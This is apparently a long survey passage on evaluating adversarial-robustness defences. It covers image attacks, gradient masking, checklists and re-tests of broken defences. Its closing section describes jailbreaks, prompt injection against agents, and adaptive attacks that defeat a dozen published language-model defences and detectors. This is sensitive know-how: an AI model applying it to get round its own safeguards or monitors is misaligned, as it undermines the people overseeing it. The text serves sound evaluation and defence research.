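Testing a model beyond the claimed perturbation budget helps check whether the attack works, but it doesn't test the defence's claim. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's developers stated. A model that fails at 64/255 may still be as robust at 8/255 as its developers said.

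Measured robustness also depends on the choice of norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard under L∞ and several other norms. Robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm than under L∞ alone. This drop depends on the budget for each norm, since a large enough budget in any norm would break every model.

### The plain gray image

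If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same gray image, because no value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The model has to give that image one label, which is correct for only one class. On a test set with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 10%, and any higher measured accuracy means the attack has failed.

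The same argument works for L2, where an image with n values is at most 0.5 × √n from plain gray. This bound is 14 for MNIST and about 27.7 for CIFAR-10.

Accuracy should usually reach the level of random guessing well before that. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit after L∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They also note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9. A defence can't have a median robustness greater than this, because the attacker could replace one digit with the other.

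Every attack should succeed on every image when the perturbation budget is unlimited, so the curve of accuracy against budget should extend far enough to show accuracy reaching 0%.

### Converting budgets

Papers give the same L∞ budget in different units, depending on how they scale pixel values:

| Levels out of 255 | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
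| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 127.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A budget of 0.063 means about 16 of the 255 pixel levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 8 if they run from -1 to 1. Some code also divides pixel values by their standard deviation before the attack runs. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.125. An evaluator who enters 0.031 instead gives the attacker only a quarter of the intended budget.

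L2 budgets need converting in the same way. An L2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD and Auto-PGD search within a fixed ε for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Other attacks, including FAB, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. They give a distance for each image, so a single run is enough to plot accuracy against ε.

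Suppose an attack of the second kind fools a model on five images with changes of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 40 levels. At a budget of 4 levels, the model still classifies three images correctly, so accuracy is 60%. At 8 levels, it is 40%. The median distance is 5 levels, while the mean is 11.8 because of the one image that needed a change of 40.

The success rate of an attack with no limit on distance is uninformative, because it should always be 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead, or counting an attack as failed if its change to the input exceeds a stated threshold.

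An evaluator can also find the smallest successful budget with a fixed-ε attack by running a binary search for each image. If the attack succeeds at 64 levels, the evaluator tries 32, and if that fails, 48. Seven runs narrow a range of 128 levels to one. The search works only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, and one of the checks below tests this.

### Checks to run before trusting a result

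Most of these checks come from the 2019 checklist. They are in a convenient order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Attack the same network without its defence. The attack should succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, it has a bug or unsuitable settings, and its failure against the defended network means nothing.
2. Measure the altered images. If any change is larger than ε, or any pixel value is outside the valid range, the attack is breaking the rules and the accuracy may be too low.
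3. Compare accuracy with and without the attack. The attacker can always leave an image alone, so an attack should never raise accuracy. If it does, the code may be using the wrong label or stepping in the wrong direction.
4. Compare many steps with one. If FGSM does better than PGD, the PGD attack is probably faulty. Plot the loss for a single image, which should mostly rise during an untargeted attack. If it doesn't, smaller steps may help.
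5. Increase ε. If accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed images that it broke at the smaller one. The step size or number of iterations may be wrong for the larger region.
6. Remove the limit on ε. If some images still survive, the attack is stuck or the code is applying it incorrectly.
7. Run a black-box attack and compare the results image by image. If it breaks more than a few images that the white-box attack missed, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
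8. Try random noise within the budget. If it finds adversarial examples that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

The last two checks are the doubling test for iterations and, for random defences, an attack with the random values fixed. Attacks that start from random points can produce small reversals by chance, so a reversal of one or two images out of 1,000 is not a concern.

The first check can go further than removing the whole defence. Developers often make other changes to a network to compensate for the defence's side effects. Carlini and colleagues suggest attacking a version that keeps those changes but has none of the defensive parts. If this version still looks robust, the extra changes are probably interfering with the attack. Similarly, if a setting is supposed to control the strength of the defence, turning that setting down should make the model vulnerable.

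For random noise, the checklist suggests at least 10,000 attempts per image. The paper's fuller advice is to test about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand attempts each, starting far from the original image and moving closer after each success. This is feasible for small models, but it takes tens of millions of forward passes.

A dispute over a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions shows why the second check matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) described adaptive attacks against it. A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack code allowed changes of up to 160/255 instead of 8/255. A change that large can turn any image gray, so a successful attack at that distance is not evidence against a classifier. The reply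 reports that the defence kept some robustness when the budget was enforced. Attack papers need the same checks as defence papers, although their errors usually make a defence look weaker than it is, not stronger.

An evaluator can also check directly whether the gradient is correct. Moving the image a short distance η in a direction v should change the loss at the rate that the gradient predicts:

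v · ∇ₓL ≈ ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025) uses this check to argue that a defence for ImageNet models doesn't mask its gradients. The test compared the two sides in ten random directions per image, and they typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. The median length of the gradient was 1.67. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the slope along it is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. If the reported differences are absolute rather than relative, they are about as large as the slopes themselves, and the test gives little evidence about whether the gradient is right. Testing along the gradient's direction would be more informative, because the slope there should equal the gradient's length.

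### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for signs that something has gone wrong. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it.

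For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and others exactly at distance ε from it.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network, but stop before its final layer.
3. Train a new final layer to give the inner points and the original image one label and the outer points another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
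4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example within the budget. The score is the share of images on which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also sample random points, about as many as the attack made queries. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack works.

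The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before, and the test led to attacks that broke both.

The first, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04. The evaluation code had not frozen batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using running averages. These averages should stay fixed after training, but they kept updating during the attack and changed the network's behaviour. Freezing the averages and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

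The second, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector to reject altered images. An attack on such a system must fool the classifier and avoid detection, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In one, the planted examples go undetected, and in the other, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

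The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

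All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the result shows how often the test catches a weak attack but not how often it rejects a good one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues think better attacks on those four defences probably exist. A high robust accuracy is therefore unreliable if the attack used to measure it scores low on the test, but any adversarial examples that attack found are still valid.

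The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the outer points. On one defence, this lowered the scores of two attacks that had left robust accuracy at 32.32% and 8.16%. A third attack, which had reduced robust accuracy to 0.71%, still scored 1.0. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds. This gives the evaluator some freedom to choose a version that the attack will pass, so a report should also include the score for random sampling.

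The standard test also requires a network with a linear final layer. Developers of defences without one would need to design their own version.

### Reading faults from the attack's path

A failed attack often leaves evidence of what went wrong in the gradients and losses along its path. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common faults into automatic checks:

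| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random draws (EOT) |
| 3. Silent success | An earlier image on the path fooled the model, but the final one does not | Keep the best image |
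| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More iterations or a larger step size |
| 5. Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss function |

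The evaluator checks the first two indicators before the attack and needs only about ten images to do so. If either indicator fires on any of these images, the evaluator should fix the problem before running the full test. Indicators 3 to 5 use the results of the full attack. The sixth is for attacks that fail even though none of the other five has fired.

Using the third indicator, Pintor and colleagues found a fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image on the attack path even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

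They then repaired the original attacks on seven defences, using 100 test images for each:

| Defence | Indicators that fired | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 4, 5, 6 | 77% | 1% |
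| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

(For JPEG compression, the text of the paper gives the final accuracy as 0.01%, but that is impossible with 100 images. The table of results has 0.01, or 1%.)

No indicator fired for an undefended network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. The repairs still needed a person to work out a better loss function or a way to include the whole defence.

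The indicators are also useful with automated attacks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left defensive distillation with 99% robust accuracy, while the version with DLR reduced it to 0%. Against "Turning a weakness into a strength", a detector-based defence, the cross-entropy version was stronger, leaving 3% robust accuracy compared with 68% for DLR. In both cases, an indicator flagged the version that failed.

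Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six newer models, five of them listed on RobustBench. The sixth indicator fired for all six models, and they concluded that all the evaluations were unreliable. The evidence supports this conclusion much better for one model than for the rest. That model appeared to be 90% accurate at 8/255, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images tried. The other five had accuracies between 47% and 65%, and the unlimited attack failed on two to five images. An attack can search the region within 8/255 well and still get stuck further out. Adaptive Auto Attack also improves on AutoAttack by very little on average, which suggests that standard attacks usually search that region well.

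If no indicator fires, the attack may still have missed something. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that none remain.

### Automated tools from 2026

Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for gradient masking before it runs any computationally intensive attacks. One of its signals is the average length of the gradient, and any value above 0.1 counts as a warning. This is almost the opposite of the first indicator above, which fires when the gradient is zero. A model whose gradients had vanished completely would get the best possible score on AUTO-ART's signal. The defence in *DRIFT*, which has a median gradient length of 1.67, would fail, although *DRIFT* presents that figure as a sign of healthy gradients.

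AUTO-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and measures how sensitive gradients are to noise. It reports masking when at least two signals indicate it. Talluri gives a detection rate of 92% on 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, but chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that rate on the same 12. Testing the tool on other defences, including some that don't mask their gradients, would show whether it works more generally.

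The gradient signal flagged two of ten RobustBench models, with robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%. Talluri presents their lower accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. But a model can have low robust accuracy because the attack works, so their lower accuracy is not evidence of gradient masking.

The tool's other screening measure compares the distances between classes with the distances within classes in the network's features. It ranked the ten models in roughly the same order as AutoAttack and took about 12 seconds of GPU time per model instead of 360. It is useful for deciding which models to test first, but it can't replace the robustness figure because it involves no attack.

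Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, insert their probes earlier, in the training data. They pick images that seem close to a decision boundary, replace each label with the most likely wrong one, and train the defended model as usual. They then attack the images for which the model has learned the wrong label, trying to recover the original one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 1% of its training images relabelled, PGD-20 at 8/255 recovered the original label for 91.10% of these images. An ordinary targeted attack on the same model succeeded 36.82% of the time.

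Part of the gap comes from the design of the test, though Jung and Szyller take it as evidence that standard evaluations miss a model's weakest points. The model learned the wrong label for an image that still looks like its original class, and the attack only has to push the prediction back towards that class. The 91.10% therefore does not estimate how often an attacker could fool the model on ordinary images. The probes are also a weaker test of the attack than the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, because a small enough change may not exist for every image. They are more useful for comparing defences, especially since Jung and Szyller repeat the attack at every budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and record the smallest one that works.

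AI agents can also help break defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini et al., the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of those with real research code. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4, one of the models used, so the same approach should break more defences today.

### The Sabre dispute

Several of these checks could have prevented a public dispute in 2024 over a defence called Sabre. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, had accepted a paper on Sabre, but Carlini (2024) argued in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the paper's evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking.

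Carlini wrote in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that the paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its own figures were enough to show that the evaluation was wrong.

The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Carlini changed one line in the original repository, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

Sabre's developers responded by adding a component that the original paper had not described, which was meant to stop the new attack. Carlini found a second bug in this version and changed one more line of code, which reduced robust accuracy to below the baseline. After the critique appeared online, the developers changed the defence again. Carlini disabled one line of code during the attack, and accuracy returned to 0%.

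The developers were entitled to improve their defence, but a component they added later can't support results they had already published. Each revision was a new defence that needed its own adaptive evaluation.

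## How far weak evaluations overstated robustness

A weak attack overstates a defence's robustness by the difference between the measured accuracy and the true robust accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this gap the model's obscurity to the attack. It usually can't be calculated because the true robust accuracy is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a minimum. If accuracy is 75% under the original attack and 10% under a stronger one, the original test overstated robustness by at least 65 percentage points.

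Four studies from 2018 to 2020 re-tested several image-classifier defences at once:

| Study | Defences | Replacement attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Nine from one 2018 conference | Approximated or averaged gradients, 100 to 10,000 iterations | Broke six completely and one partially |
| Uesato and colleagues | Five, each an example of one approach | PGD through the whole system, or a score-based attack | Four fell to 10% or less |
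| Tramèr and colleagues | Thirteen from three leading conferences | A separate attack for each | Weakened all thirteen |
| Croce and Hein | Over 50 models from 35 papers | AutoAttack, with fixed settings | Lower accuracy for all but one |

Athalye and colleagues came closest to covering a whole group of defences. They examined the nine papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine papers presented a method for detecting altered images, which its developers had not intended as a defence.

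Uesato and colleagues chose five defences to illustrate different approaches, trying to pick the strongest of each kind. Their choices included the winner and the runner-up of the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They suspected in advance that all of the defences except adversarial training had faced weak tests.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that had passed review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They published results for every defence they had selected. Most of the thirteen papers included some kind of adaptive attack, though three (on a sparse Fourier transform, a new training loss and a low-precision ensemble) did not analyse adaptive attacks explicitly. The developers acknowledged that the new attacks worked in all but one case, where nobody replied.

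Croce and Hein used any recent model they could obtain and retrained some from released code. Several developers did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

Four defences appear in both 2018 studies, and the results are a useful check on each other because the groups worked separately and used partly different attacks. PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical pixel patterns before classifying it, kept 9% accuracy in one study and about 10% in the other. A defence that randomly resizes and pads each image kept 0% and 1%, although Uesato and colleagues gave the attacker only a quarter of the budget. Of Guo and colleagues' input transformations, the strongest fell to 0% in one study and JPEG compression did so in the other. Adversarial training kept about 47% in both.

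### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

The table below compares twelve defences. Each claimed figure comes either from the original paper or from the re-testers' reproduction of its test. All the tests used L∞ budgets of about 8/255, except those of the guided denoiser (2/255) and ensemble diversity (0.01, or about 2.6/255).

| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested | Main cause of the gap | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
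| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 80% | 30% | Masked gradients | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Attack fitted to a few fixed patterns | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Masked gradients | Athalye and colleagues |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | Attack ignored the defence | Uesato and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% | Masked gradients | Tramèr and colleagues |
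| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Masked gradients | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Small steps, too few iterations | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Attack averaged finished images, not gradients | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% | Attack followed one random draw at a time | Tramèr and colleagues |
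| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Wrong loss | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | Wrong loss | Croce and Hein |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% | Step size or iterations | Croce and Hein |

Croce and Hein did not diagnose each defence separately, so the causes in the last two rows are inferred from which AutoAttack components succeeded.

The guided denoiser, the 2017 winner, is the simplest case. Its developers described one of their tests as white-box, but they made the altered images for the network without the denoiser. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so Uesato and colleagues could run PGD, an existing attack, through both networks together. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

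A weak evaluation also overstated the robustness of a detector that flags images with unlikely pixel patterns. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, the detector caught 99.7% of the images altered by an attacker who did not know about it. It caught none when the attacker also gave the altered images pixel patterns that the detector rated as likely.

Masked gradients were harder to overcome. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so an attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps. The original results already gave reason for doubt, because a transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues defeated the encoding with BPDA.

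The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which took two million gradient computations per image.

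Numerical instability made the defence based on error-correcting codes look more robust than it was. Each network in an ensemble made a different yes-or-no prediction about the image, and the defence combined these predictions through an unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. The developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Their attack must have been failing, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image plain gray. They nevertheless took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

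Even an evaluation that looks good can overstate robustness, as happened with asymmetrical adversarial training. This defence combines a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand attack, and wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". But the original attack raised the scores of detectors for wrong classes in general, when it only needed to fool the detector for the predicted class. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

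Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the results. It seemed to raise a network's accuracy under attack from 42.5% to about 57%. When every step of the attack included the blending, accuracy was 43.9%, so almost all of the improvement disappeared.

### How often more iterations would have been enough

More iterations alone explain few of these gaps. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences at least partially, and for six of them the attack needed a different way of computing gradients. The seventh, the detector, failed on high-confidence adversarial examples made without taking it into account. One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, had been tested only against a single-step attack. More steps would have been an obvious improvement, but the attack also had to average its gradients over ten random draws because the defence randomly switches off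 parts of the network.

A redesigned attack may still need many iterations. Athalye and colleagues note that attacks that use approximate gradients often need more steps, because no single step is exactly right.

Tramèr and colleagues classified their thirteen attacks by the kinds of change each one needed. Only the attack on ensemble diversity needed nothing except better optimisation, and even there, tripling the step size lowered accuracy more than the extra iterations did. Other cases show why iterations were not enough:

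- On k-winners-take-all, PGD with 400 steps instead of 40 did not reliably make progress, and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.
- On a defence built from generative models, extra iterations were ineffective. An attack on the one part of the score that mattered brought accuracy below 5%.
- On ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, 200 steps reproduced the developers' 50%. Averaging each step over 40 draws reduced it to 32%.

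For asymmetrical adversarial training, once the loss had been corrected, raising the steps from 100 to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

Croce and Hein's results allow a rougher count. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below the developers' claims on 13 of 49 models without random components, eleven of which appear in the paper's main table of results. One component of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, is similar to the attack many developers had already run, but it uses 100 iterations and sets the step size automatically. Alone, it reduced accuracy to more than 10 points below the claim on four of the eleven models and 0.6 points below on one, but left accuracy above the claim on the other six.

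Better settings therefore explain much of the overstatement in at most four of those eleven cases, and the step size may account for some of that effect. The cross-entropy attack found lower robustness than the developers reported for 21 of the 49 models, and the version with targeted DLR loss did so for 45. Logit pairing is an unusually clear case of too few iterations, because it lost most of its apparent robustness when researchers ran PGD for longer.

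### What held up

Standard adversarial training lost little or no accuracy in the re-tests that included it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed by Mądry and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues' score-based attack left a network trained in the same way with 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD. The score-based attack succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 47.0% to 44.0%.

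A loss of this size was typical in Croce and Hein's study, where the median drop for the 46 models in the main table was about four points. They lowered every reported accuracy except one, which was 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. That model's developers had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

The name "adversarial training" does not guarantee a sound result, however. These five CIFAR-10 defences all train on altered images:

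| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The three networks with the highest claimed accuracy under attack had the lowest accuracy when re-evaluated. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left each of them above its claimed accuracy, but targeted DLR reduced all three to below 38%. A developer who relied on cross-entropy, the usual loss, would have concluded that they were the best of the group.

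Adding another defence to adversarial training could also make a network less robust. ME-Net's 32% is lower than the 40% or more that the same architecture achieves with adversarial training alone, and thermometer encoding had a similar effect. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to weak attacks during training. If the attack fails to find images that fool the model, the model doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

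For a few networks, a mathematical proof limits how much the re-test could be overstating robustness. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study had a claimed accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a guaranteed minimum of 32.24%. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, so the close agreement between AutoAttack results and guarantees may not extend to other kinds of defence.

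### RobustBench results in mid-2026

A large WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. It is 93.68% accurate on unaltered images. In a June 2026 paper, Wang also lists it first.

On CIFAR-100, with the same budget, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%, from a 2023 network with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images. The attacks are untargeted in both cases.

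Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives averages for all four of the leaderboard's tracks, from a study published in July 2026:

| Track | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

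The newest models on the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2024. The best robust accuracy is now almost 30 points higher than the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Unlike many earlier claims, this improvement was measured by running the same strong attack on both networks.

AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. RobustBench therefore publishes the best known accuracy as well. For most entries the two figures are the same or nearly so, but the difference matters for components that developers add to an already robust network:

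| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the leading CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE, on CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

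In all four cases, the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a further attack left the combined system less accurate than the original network. The further attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with approximated gradients. For the neural ODE, it was enough to make altered images for the original network and add them to the AutoAttack results.

Bunzel names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. That is correct for AutoAttack alone, but the current record is 73.71%.

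### Why there is no overall failure rate

The four studies give very different failure rates: seven of nine, four of five, thirteen of thirteen, and 13 of 49 if a failure means losing more than 10 points. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose the defences and what they counted as a failure.

Athalye and colleagues' failure rate is the easiest to interpret because they selected defences by conference and type of claim. It covers white-box defences without proofs at ICLR 2018. The two excluded papers with proofs were probably among the least likely to fail, so the rate for all the conference's defences may have been lower.

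The other two small studies can't give a rate for defences in general. Uesato and colleagues chose four defences that they suspected had hidden weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues did not select by result, but they wanted a variety of ideas, which favoured unusual defences over the many small variations on adversarial training. Such variations make up a large share of Croce and Hein's models, which helps explain why the typical drop for those models was so much smaller.

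Croce and Hein's sample is the broadest, but it depends on which developers shared their work. Those who did not reply may have had weaker defences or lost the code. Some papers also contributed several models. For example, seven of nine results for randomised defences fell by more than 10 points, but those seven came from only two papers.

Croce and Hein found overestimates of more than 10 points for 13 of 49 deterministic models and seven of nine randomised results, or 20 of 58 altogether. Later descriptions can make the findings sound more uniform than they are, as when Talluri writes that the pair documented overestimates this large "in most cases".

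Publication may add another bias, because researchers who try and fail to break a defence often have no result to publish. Papers about individual broken defences, such as the critiques of Sabre and of diffusion-based purification, therefore show that overstatement continued after 2020 but not how common it is.

A re-test can also undercount failures, because a defence that survives it may fail a stronger one. The count of 13 in 49 is therefore a minimum for the models that Croce and Hein tested, but it can't be applied to all published defences.

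## Attempts and attacker access in tests of language-model defences

Developers train large language models, which write text in response to a prompt, to refuse certain requests. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the model is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while doing a task for the user. Prompt injection is mainly a concern for agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or deleting files.

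Like a test on images, a test of a defence against either attack depends on what the tester lets the attacker know and how much effort the tester allows.

### How text changes the test

PGD works on images because it can change every pixel value slightly. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only replace one token with another. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change in a token's internal representation, but replacing the token changes that representation by a large amount, so the prediction is often wrong.

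Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe current gradient-based attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their example is GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise 20 tokens.

The settings from image tests have rough counterparts:

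| Image test | Language-model test |
|---|---|
| Iterations | Queries, or rounds of revising the attack text |
| Restarts | Fresh attempts at the same goal |
| Perturbation budget | Where the attacker's text can appear, and how long it can be |
| Class scores | Probabilities for each token, or a detector's confidence score |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | Share of ordinary tasks the system completes |

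The perturbation budget has the weakest counterpart in tests of language-model defences. Attackers can usually write any text in the places they control, so evaluators can't check an attack by raising ε until it must succeed. Evaluators can at least check that the model can do the attacker's task when a user openly asks for it. If it can't, a failed injection is weak evidence that the defence works.

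Success is also harder to score than with image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong, because someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Evaluators often leave this decision to another model, which an attack can also fool. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Attacks on agents are easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

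### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the target model: white-box, black-box with scores (here, the probabilities behind the output), and black-box with only the model's output text.

The study used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks need white-box access. In reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. Search-based attacks keep the most promising candidates and ask a language model to vary them. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition for the study.

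For each of twelve published defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These are the highest rates the new automated attacks achieved:

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
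| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

(The Data Sentinel figure is the system's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about the same as without the defence.)

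The contrast with static attacks is clearest where both figures come from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, which simulates an agent handling email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

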